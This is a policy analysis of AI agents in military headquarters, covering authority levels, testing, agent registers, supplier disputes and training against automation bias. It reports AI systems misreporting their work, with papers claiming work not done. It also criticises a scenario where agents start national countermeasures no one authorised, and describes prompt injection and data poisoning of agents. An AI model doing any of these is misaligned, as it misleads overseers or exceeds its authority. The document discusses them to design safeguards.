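*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that early decision-support systems in intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive before human review begins. It sets out five levels of autonomy, from AI that gathers data to systems that act on their own. By the second level, where the AI only prioritises options, its framing starts to shape what people think before they deliberate. Annett and Giordano conclude that risk rises when people stop engaging with the work, whatever the level of autonomy.

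Requiring a person to approve every step would be no better. If an officer spent 30 seconds on each of the brigade's 600 messages, reading them would take five hours, and the crossing would be over before the officer finished.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests basing an agent's authority on what is at stake. An agent might collect more sensor data by itself, while a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's express approval. He warns that a series of harmless steps can add up to serious harm, so checking each one separately is not enough. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce the limits, since an enemy who can manipulate a model's inputs may also be able to make it bypass its own safeguards. Each proposed action would have one of four outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

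Oktenli wants systems to stop whenever authorisation is missing. That is a good default for a strike but a bad one for a filter, which may suppress a warning if it stops passing messages on. When a watch agent can't place a message on the map, the safer default is to show the message to an analyst.

### Authority by task

Scale AI's policy brief proposes three levels of authority for agents: advise, recommend and orchestrate. It doesn't define them, but a staff could use the following definitions. An agent that advises gathers and presents material. An agent that recommends also ranks options or favors one. An agent that orchestrates assigns tasks to other systems within set limits.

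An agent's authority would vary with its function, the level of command and the consequences of an error. Scale AI thinks machines can soon give more support to planning, logistics, battle management and the merging of intelligence feeds, while lethal or politically sensitive functions need more human judgment. Function alone is a poor guide. At the river, the routine-sounding task of merging intelligence produced the false "two sources" behind a recommendation to shell a quarry. Authority should therefore depend on what people will do with the output. Level of command also matters, because a wrong fuel forecast might delay one battalion for a morning but could halt a whole campaign if a theatre headquarters relied on it.

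The table below is an invented example for a brigade with a working network and several hours before its operation. No force has published a scheme this detailed.

| Task | Authority level | Check a person must make | Time allowed | Fallback mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics forecast | Coordinate: may order routine resupply up to a limit | The logistics officer compares the forecast with the previous day's real use and approves anything above the limit | 30 minutes a day | Standard consumption tables and radio reports from units |
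| Intelligence summary | Advise | An analyst opens the original report behind every claim that could change the plan, and samples the dropped messages | 20 minutes; an urgent warning goes forward at once, marked "unchecked" | Analysts sort messages by place and source, and keep a paper map |
| Course of action | Recommend, after the staff has written its own concept | A planner reads the discarded options, questions the assumptions and ranks the plans again with other weights | 60 minutes | The staff develops one plan by hand on the commander's direction |
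| Target nomination | Advise: may present a candidate with evidence, but not rank it or add it to the target list | An analyst confirms from recent original sources what is there and who is nearby; a lawyer reviews the case; the commander decides | 30 minutes if urgent; if time runs out, the target stays off the list | The staff nominates targets by hand |

An agent gets the highest authority level for fuel orders because a person can compare its forecast with actual consumption every day, and a modest over-order does little harm. It gets the lowest level for targeting because nobody can undo a strike.

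Under these rules, the analyst at the river would have opened the patrol's report by 02:34 and found the word "may" and the untested source. A nomination, if the brigade still wanted one, would have taken until about 03:04, a delay of 50 minutes instead of none. If the launchers were real, they could have moved or fired in that time. The drone could have kept watching them, and troops under fire could have defended themselves under their ordinary rules without waiting for an agent's nomination.

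The checks might still have missed the families. If the analyst sampled 20 of the 580 dropped messages at random, the chance of picking the aid group's was about 3%. A search for the quarry by its map name would also have missed the message, which used a local name. Somebody had to ask the patrol what the villagers call the quarry. Such a check is easy to write into a procedure, but probably only after someone has studied how a filter fails.

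Commanders will often have less time than the table allows. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes commanders who must judge AI target recommendations within 90 seconds. It also notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard. Nobody could do the table's target check in 90 seconds, so doctrine would have to state which targets staffs must hold when time is that short and which a commander may attack on less evidence, such as a launcher already firing on troops.

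Authority should also change when the network fails. Scale AI would limit cut-off headquarters to narrower tools that run on local computers, with clear fallback modes. Nichols wants nearly the opposite, since he thinks the test of a subordinate is whether it can carry out the commander's intent alone. He would give units smaller models on hardware they control. That would keep an agent running, but its information would still go out of date. A cut-off agent should therefore lose authority first on tasks where facts change fastest, such as nominating targets, for which day-old imagery is not good enough. Day-old reports may still be good enough for a fuel forecast.

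### Delegation and disagreement

A table like this works only if everyone knows who may change it. Suppose the commander is asleep at 02:14 and a captain is running the headquarters. The Army already has commanders name the decisions they keep for themselves, and that rule could apply here. The captain might approve extra fuel and order more surveillance but have to wake the commander to approve a target. Doctrine would also need to state whether a subordinate commander can raise an agent's authority above the level a superior has set. It would be safer if subordinates could only lower that level and a new commander had to confirm every level on taking over.

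Recommendations sent between headquarters also need a rule. If the division's agent sends the brigade's agent a proposed route, the brigade may mistake it for an order. Doctrine could prevent this by stating that an agent's message carries no command authority until a named officer issues it.

Agents that task other agents are harder to control. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes a hypothetical logistics agent that sees signs of a coming attack in commodity prices and tasks an intelligence agent and a planning agent. The planning agent activates reserve agents, alerts the human planners and signals other AI systems to start national-level countermeasures. The piece presents this scenario as an example of useful initiative, and two of its three authors disclose that they are Scale AI executives. But nobody in the scenario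 authorises the countermeasures, and a human planner who started them would far exceed any authority that a headquarters can delegate.

The number of tasks can also grow quickly. If one agent can task three others, and each of those can task three more, four rounds produce 120 new agents. *The Digital Battle Staff*, an online paper that applies military organisation to AI, describes how soldiers receive a narrow task, clear limits and a defined end state, and treats this as a model for coordinating agents. Doctrine could add that no agent may pass on more authority than it has, that every task must carry the name of the officer whose authority it uses, and that a person must approve any task outside the headquarters. The brigade commander might still let an agent redirect a drone for 20 minutes, but would have to decide beforehand which areas must never go unwatched.

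Agents will sometimes disagree. In the same imagined scene, the intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but the planning agent goes ahead. Jensen and colleagues don't explain why the planning agent's view should prevail. In their CSIS report, Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a staff without a way to settle such disputes could split into conflicting efforts, and they want officers trained to arbitrate.

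When two agents disagree, a third could choose between them, but it may share their model, data and mistakes. It would also hide the disagreement, which is often the most useful thing for the commander to see. Suppose the brigade's logistics agent forecasts that fuel will last until 09:00, while the planning agent assumes it will last until noon. Which figure is right is a question of fact, so the logistics officer should find out. If it is 09:00, the commander must decide whether to cross anyway. Until this is settled, neither agent should issue further tasks that depend on it.

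## What must be tested, tracked and secured before reliance?

When two agents disagree about how long the fuel will last, a logistics officer can work out the right figure by hand. But a staff can't check everything its agents produce this way, so it needs to know beforehand how often each agent is right and what kinds of mistakes it makes. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI for operations excludes the kind of AI that most of these agents use.

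### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how independent testers should examine AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see. They assess the consequences of errors and whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. If several models work together, testers consider the combined result as well as each model. Once the system is in service, the program needs a monitoring plan and a list of changes that would trigger new tests.

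However, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models inside most decision-support agents. The department said it would extend the manual when test procedures for such AI matured. Most of the methods would carry over to a language model, and one paragraph lists hallucinations among the problems to test for. But a program manager could truthfully say that the manual requires none of these methods for an agent that uses one. A companion guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), gives non-binding advice on tests during development, including tests of whether users' trust matches a system's reliability.

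Congress has ordered a broader assessment framework, but Agent Network's first targeting agents could arrive before it is due. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Pentagon has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework and until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a filter that one brigade built for 40 people would not have to be assessed.

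The department may also lack testers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the Pentagon cut its operational test office by half. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Khlaaf argues that commercial models would probably fail to meet the usual standards for critical military systems. Her claim is a prediction, since nobody has published such tests, and the models have improved since she made it.

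### Certifying one agent for one job

A certificate should cover a complete agent, because the same model can perform very differently in different software. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a November 2026 test of agents on personal chores such as handling email and bills. One model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another.

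The certificate should also name the job. For the watch agent at the river, the job might be to sort up to 1,000 messages a night for one brigade and pass on every message that bears on the commander's priorities. Sorting messages for a division or using the agent's output to nominate targets would be a different job and would need a new test.

The test messages should resemble the real feed, with its duplicates, misspellings and local place names. Old exercises are a good source, though their messages are usually tidier than those from frightened villagers. The testers should withhold some messages from the agent's developers, as testers do under the Pentagon's manual.

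Next, someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose two agents each sort and summarise 1,000 test messages.

| Error | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a place, but the meaning is clear | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Gets a time or a unit's strength wrong | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Drops a warning about civilians, or reports a guess as fact | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Number of errors | | 64 | 17 |
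| Weighted total | | 100 | 460 |

Agent A makes nearly four times as many errors but is the safer choice. The staff that will use the agent should set the weights, since a supplier has a reason to weight its own agent's faults lightly. The worst errors should also have a separate limit, so that correct spelling cannot make up for a dropped warning. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a similar rule in a civilian test of legal work, where a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

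Agent A made no severe errors in 1,000 trials, but testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 0.3%. The brigade receives 600 messages a night, so that rate could still mean nearly two severe errors every night. To be equally confident of fewer than one a month, testers would need about 54,000 trials without a severe error. Software can run that many, but experts would have to write and mark them. Testing before use can therefore rule out a bad agent more easily than it can show that a good one is safe, and analysts would still have to sample the dropped messages every night.

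Testers should also run each case several times. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its score on a single attempt would be higher, and a busy staff would usually make only one. On ShellBench, the best agent succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result also broke at least one safety requirement, so testers need to examine how an agent reached its answer.

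Tests should also include the people who will use the agent. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies asked companies for a shared testing system called MYSTIC DEPOT. They wanted to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and to simulate failing networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026). The comparison matters because people and AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone if people overrule good advice and accept bad advice. A simple test would give analysts 40 summaries, ten of them with planted errors, and count how many errors they catch.

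### Retesting at the speed of model releases

The Pentagon's January strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, finds that security authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months. The services also do not formally recognise one another's certificates.

There is a good case for adopting new models quickly, because a staff that waits six months may be using a clearly worse one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a difficult software test, up from 56.3% for the previous version. But a better average can hide new mistakes, and the brigade would care more about a new tendency to omit warnings than about a gain in coding.

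Courtney proposes reviewing AI tools at three speeds, depending on their function. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, logistics tools and aids to intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's work, and targeting systems would go through the full process. Varying the speed is sensible, but sorting by function would give the agent that reported "two sources" at the river only the 15-day review, because it was an intelligence aid. The full process also follows the manual that excludes generative AI.

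A brigade could speed up retesting by keeping its test messages and rerunning them overnight whenever the model, instructions, tools or data feeds change. Experts would grade only the answers that changed. The old version would stay in service until the new one passed.

### Five steps at 95%

The report about the quarry went through five steps: filtering, looking for confirmation, summarising, planning and ranking. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95^5). For the chain to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

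A human check can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the person looks at. The table assumes the person corrects every error they find and leaves correct work alone.

| Check | Share of final results that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| A person checks one step against its sources and catches 80% of that step's errors | 81% |
| A person reads only the final summary and catches 20% of all errors | 82% |
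| A person checks the whole chain against the sources and catches 80% of all errors | 95% |

The catch rates are invented, and the test with planted errors would supply real ones. The independence of the steps is also an assumption. If one cause, such as a misread place name, spoils all five steps together, the chain fails less often than calculated, perhaps only 5% of the time. But a second agent running the same model would probably misread the name too, whereas a person who knows the area might not.

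### What scores for current models show

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm did not run all the models at the same effort setting, but the differences are large.

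These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest would give about six wrong answers. One that answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest would also give about six, and would decline to answer 44 times. The first is more useful, but its errors are harder to find because they look like its 90 correct answers. The test also measures recall, whereas a staff agent works largely from documents. It does show that models differ in how often they guess, so a headquarters that switches models may have to change how it checks them.

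Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand, using the standard they apply to colleagues. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered met the standard for employees on any task.

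That standard is demanding, and two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's work also involves no enemy, no classified feeds and few four-hour deadlines. Its results are more useful to a staff as a warning about how to test models. A general benchmark missed a 17-point difference in real work. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a model should not be the only judge of its own estimates.

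Tests closer to military work are scarce. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* finds that studies of language-model benchmarks grew from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025, but argues that the military needs many more benchmarks of its own. MA-Bench, which tests mission analysis, is one of the few public military benchmarks.

### Must language models fail at complex tasks?

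Defense One quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, who argues that a language model must hallucinate when a task needs more calculation than the model can do, and that no amount of testing will fix this. A model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time and can do only a limited amount of calculation for each. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result in computer science, shows that some problems need more steps than any given limit allows.

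The argument is sound for a model that answers at once. Suppose the brigade asks for the quickest order in which a truck can visit 12 supply points. There are about 479 million possible orders, and the model cannot compare them all while writing one short reply. But an agent can write and run a small program that finds the best order, then read the result. It can also reason at length, since generating more tokens lets it do more calculation. The theorem limits how much can be calculated in a given number of steps, as it does for people and ordinary computers, but agents can take a great many steps.

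Recent results are also evidence against a low limit on the complexity of work agents can handle. Hindustan Times reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Few staff products are that complex. But agents can run code at every step to see whether it crashes, and they can't get that kind of feedback on a plan for a river crossing until the brigade starts to cross.

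Tools also do not prevent an agent from setting up the problem wrongly. If the database lists a destroyed bridge as open, the program will return the quickest route across it. Sikka's advice to take "extreme care" where accuracy matters is right, but poor data and unnoticed mistakes are better reasons for it.

### A register of agents

The Pentagon already struggles to track how its agents perform, and Defense One adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. In April 2026, people in the department built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Reviewing each agent for one hour would take about 50 years of full-time labour.

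But most of those agents do not need a review, because an agent that only tidies one officer's notes, for example, can do little harm. A workable rule would require registration when an agent's output enters an estimate, an order or a target file that other people use. Command systems could partly enforce this rule by accepting data only from registered agents, though they could not stop somebody from pasting in text from an unregistered one.

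Nichols has already proposed counting agents as the Pentagon counts its forces. For the brigade's watch agent, an entry might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The brigade's intelligence officer; the deputy when the officer is away |
| Approved job | Sort up to 1,000 messages a night for this brigade |
| Not approved for | Deleting messages, nominating targets |
| Version | Model, instructions, tools and data feeds, each with a number and date |
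| Last test | 1,000 messages on 3 November; no severe errors; misses some local place names |
| Expiry | 90 days, or when the owner changes post |
| Withdrawal | Any duty officer may suspend it; only the owner may restore it |

The platform could fill in the version and the list of users automatically, so people would only have to enter the judgments. Tying the expiry to the owner's posting matters because staff officers move often, and a copied agent can easily stay in use after everyone who understands it has left.

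The Pentagon's published advice to software teams already covers much of the version control needed. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends that teams treat prompts like code by numbering, auditing and protecting each version. It also recommends that they log prompts, outputs and agents' actions, and be able to return to an earlier model.

The platform should keep the log, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed scientific integrity checks. Most of the failures involved claims of work the systems had not done, and some papers gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs. The exact count is uncertain because another AI model graded the papers, and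 the scientists agreed with its judgments of quality only about two-thirds of the time.

Logs also make withdrawing an agent more useful. If the intelligence officer finds that the watch agent has been dropping messages with local place names, suspending it prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in the plan. With a log, the officer can list every estimate that used the agent's output and ask the people who wrote them to check them.

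### Stricter rules for code than for advice

Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has had firm rules for one kind of AI output, computer code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-written change to functions critical to security or safety. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. MeriTalk notes that suppliers must also let designated authorities audit how people use their services.

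A staff could adapt these rules for intelligence by marking an agent's estimate as unverified until an analyst has opened the sources, and by including the model version in the estimate's record. At present, a script that an agent writes to draw the quarry on a map has to pass a code review, but the instruction has no review rule for a sentence the same agent writes, such as "probable rocket launchers, two sources".

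A Department of War instruction requires measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", a check that the capability meets them before deployment, and continuous monitoring afterwards. The instruction applies to nearly all of the department's software, so a planning agent that the Pentagon buys is probably covered. It is less clear whether an agent that a captain creates by typing a description counts as software, though the department could clarify this in one sentence.

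### Poisoned data and deceptive messages

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. An attacker can corrupt the data from which a model learns (data poisoning), plant false entries in a database that an agent consults, or write messages meant to mislead the agent. Language models are particularly vulnerable because they may treat text in a document as an instruction. For example, an agent might obey the words "ignore the other reports" in an intercepted letter, which would make a human analyst suspicious.

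Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal this weakness. Courtney quotes the US standards institute NIST as acknowledging that attacks on AI currently outnumber and overpower the available defences. The Pentagon's test manual requires tests of poisoning and evasion in its rules on survivability, so Courtney's claim that it does not require adversarial testing as a formal phase is only partly fair. The larger problem is again that the manual leaves out generative AI.

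Since no filter will stop every attack, it is safer to limit what a deceived agent can do. The watch agent needs permission to read and rank messages, but not to delete them or task a drone. Headquarters can also record where each database entry came from, have specialists attack an agent before it enters service, and require a second source that the agent did not choose. Each measure takes time or adds inconvenience.

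### Dependence on suppliers

A headquarters can also lose an agent over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes" and held that a private company had no right to define them. Anthropic held that some uses were so harmful that no contract was worth enabling them.

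Around the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US forces were relying heavily on Claude within Maven for operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting the move would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, March 2026).

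The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither decision concerns how reliable Claude is as an adviser.

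NSPM-11 favors the government. In it, the White House says that no supplier may be able to disable or secretly alter a system. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, unless the agencies grant a waiver of up to a year. Breaking Defense reports that the waiver could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos.

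The government has a strong argument that a commander should not lose the intelligence feed during an operation because a company has changed its mind. The rule against unapproved changes would also help testers, since an unannounced update makes their results out of date, but the rule could delay an urgent repair.

The case for cancelling contracts over limits on use is weaker. A supplier that refuses in advance to sell its model for one purpose does not gain the power to switch it off later. A supplier may also know of faults that make its model unfit for a task, and it has less reason to mention them if it fears losing its contracts. However, if a government accepted every supplier's conditions, each agent could have different limits, and a staff officer could not be expected to remember them all. The effect on a headquarters is much the same whether the supplier withdraws the model or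 the government cancels the contract.

The Pentagon's answer is to use several suppliers. In March it began asking 25 "power users" in five regional commands to try rival models. The Star reports that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that users got better results by adjusting the prompts for each one. The official who described the tests gave no error rates, and experienced users' approval of a model does not show that it makes few serious mistakes. A second supplier protects a headquarters only if someone has already rewritten the agent's instructions for the second model and tested them on the same job.

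## What must commanders and staffs be trained to do?

A staff can learn from tests and registers how often an agent errs, but someone still has to notice each error as it happens. The War College player who defended an unworkable plan because "the machine said it was okay" missed one. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how common that reaction is and what training might change.

### How people respond to machine advice

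In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

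People's willingness to change an answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident, because they feel they understand AI before they have learned where it fails. If so, a short introductory course could make some officers more likely to over-rely on an agent.

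The study compared different people and trained nobody, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. Few participants were near the top of the scale, which makes the 16% uncertain. Changing an answer can also be the right choice. Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The results for people who did badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge helps. When those with little AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, they corrected a mistake about half the time and introduced one the other half. For those with the most background, nearly 70% of changes were corrections.

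Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. About half of those rounds contained wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

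Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right. The adjustment should account for some of that, but not for any difference in effort between cadets earning course credit and members of the public filling in a survey.

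Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups did this far more often than they made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong advice. These figures are probably much too high. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that one would expect (about 524, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept the same answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

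Under-reliance is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure, over-reliance, in two 2003 accidents in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. They say the accidents happened partly because identification software failed and crews were used to leaving it on its automatic settings. Training officers only to distrust software would prepare them for situations like the Patriot accidents but make errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

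### Labels, explanations and delays

Cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the matched public group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the label gave no indication of whether the advice was right, because that was decided by chance. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, and a supplier's exaggerated claim would probably have worked on them just as well. A label on an agent's estimate is useful only if it reports a real test on the same job.

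Explanations of an AI's output do not always help people judge it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph on why the quarry probably holds rocket launchers might therefore have made the brigade's commander more confident without improving the estimate.

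Neither aircraft experiment made people wait before accepting advice, so neither can show whether a forced delay helps. The review suggests that how people use the time matters most. If the approval button stays grey for a minute, an officer can open the patrol's report or simply wait for the minute to pass.

As agents become more reliable, people may check their work less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has found nothing wrong in 200 summaries has little reason to read the next one closely. Training therefore has to expose staffs to the agent failures they no longer see in daily work.

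### The training that exists

The Pentagon gave its staff AI tools much faster than it trained staff to use them. Joint Base San Antonio reports that when GenAI.mil opened, Defense Secretary Hegseth told every member of the department to start using it immediately, and that the tool reminds users to double-check its output. The department offered free training to all employees. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that by June 50,000 people had signed up for training and others were on a waiting list. About one person had signed up for every 30 GenAI.mil users, though some of the rest may have learned from their own service or from colleagues.

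Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was not worried and compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser. The comparison works for misuse, such as looking up forbidden material, but doesn't help with an honest user who forwards a plausible but false estimate.

Every Marine must complete a 45-minute online AI course by 31 December 2026, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026). The course consists of interview-style segments and aims at awareness rather than technical skill. The Marine Corps was also developing intermediate and advanced courses. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to release those soon, since people who stop after 45 minutes may know just enough to be overconfident.

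The Army's staff college goes much further, with a 48-hour elective that 130 students took in the 2026 academic year, according to DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman*. Nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience of using AI in operations. The students learned how language models work and then built agents for their next units. The college expects nearly three times as many students to leave with these skills next year, and plans to move some early lessons into the course that everyone takes. According to Hauck, students in the college's AI wargame had only two hours of instruction, though this included how to override the software's output.

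The elective seems good at teaching students to build AI tools. It is less clear that it teaches them to check an agent's work, because the article describes no exercise in which students had to catch an agent's mistake. One graduate, Maj. Andrew Fletcher, said he now views data "in a way that can be made use of by AI". That habit helps someone who designs a database, but it could be a handicap in an intelligence section, because an analyst might overlook information the software can't use, such as the aid group's message about the quarry.

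The Army is also creating specialists through 49B, an officer field for AI and machine learning. It set up the field on 31 October 2025 and took applications from 5 January to 6 February 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2025). Those selected were due to transfer by 1 October. The Army did not say how many officers it wanted. These specialists could maintain a headquarters' agents and test messages, but a brigade with one 49B officer still needs an analyst on every shift who can tell when a summary is wrong.

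People who run training mostly agree that access to AI tools achieves little by itself. At the Marine Corps staff college, Chapa and Cantu found that many students started out eager, but most struggled to get useful results and grew frustrated. They recommend structured introductions, practice on realistic scenarios and coaching by a few well-trained colleagues. Maj. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, wants instruction tied to people's daily duties, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. Both recommendations are mainly meant to get people to use AI more and better, and neither sets a minimum standard that an officer must meet before relying on it.

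### Five skills and how to inspect them

A training standard could require five skills. The tests and pass marks below are suggestions that a force would have to adjust after trying them on real staffs.

| Skill | Inspector's test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Write a task for an agent | Give the officer an ambiguous report and ask for a written task | The task asks an open question, names the sources, sets limits and tells the agent when to stop and ask |
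| Form an estimate first | Take ten recent recommendations and compare the time of the officer's own note with the time the officer opened the agent's answer | In nine cases the note came first, gave a likely answer and named a fact that would change it |
| Check against independent sources | Provide 40 summaries with their sources, ten of them with planted errors | The officer catches at least eight errors and rejects no more than three of the 30 sound summaries |
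| Know how the tool fails | Show 20 past tasks, five of which the agent got wrong, and ask the officer to pick out those five before seeing its answers | At least three correct |
| Plan without it | Disconnect the agents without warning halfway through an exercise | The staff issues a usable order on time and can show where its facts came from |

The first skill is deciding what to ask an agent, which involves more than writing prompts. At the river crossing, the second agent looked only for rocket launchers. An officer could have asked it what vehicles were in the quarry and who else was there. People don't need to know how a model works to see that this is a better question.

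One reason to form an estimate before seeing the agent's advice is that, in the staff trials, teams that began with their own plan were better at questioning the software's. The two aircraft experiments can't show whether this helps, because all the participants answered before they saw any advice. The commander at the river saw the advice first, and people who do so may be easier to sway. Writing a two-line note of the estimate takes a minute, and without one an officer can't be sure afterwards whether the agent changed their mind.

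The checking test must count sound summaries wrongly rejected as well as errors missed, because an analyst who rejected all 40 summaries would catch every planted error and still be useless. With only ten planted errors, luck also affects who passes. An analyst who catches half of all errors on average would find eight or more about 5% of the time, while one who catches 80% would find fewer than eight about a third of the time. If analysts were allowed one retake with new material, about 90% of the stronger ones would pass, as would about 11% of the weaker ones.

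People also pay more attention in an examination than in the middle of an ordinary night shift. An inspector could slip two false summaries into a week's normal work and see who finds them. Someone would have to remove any false summary the staff missed before it was used in an order, so this test is safe only away from operations.

Officers can prepare for the fourth test only if their headquarters keeps a record of its agent's failures and lets trainees reproduce them. Whenever the model changed, the headquarters would need to update the record and retest its officers. An officer who guessed would pass about 7% of the time.

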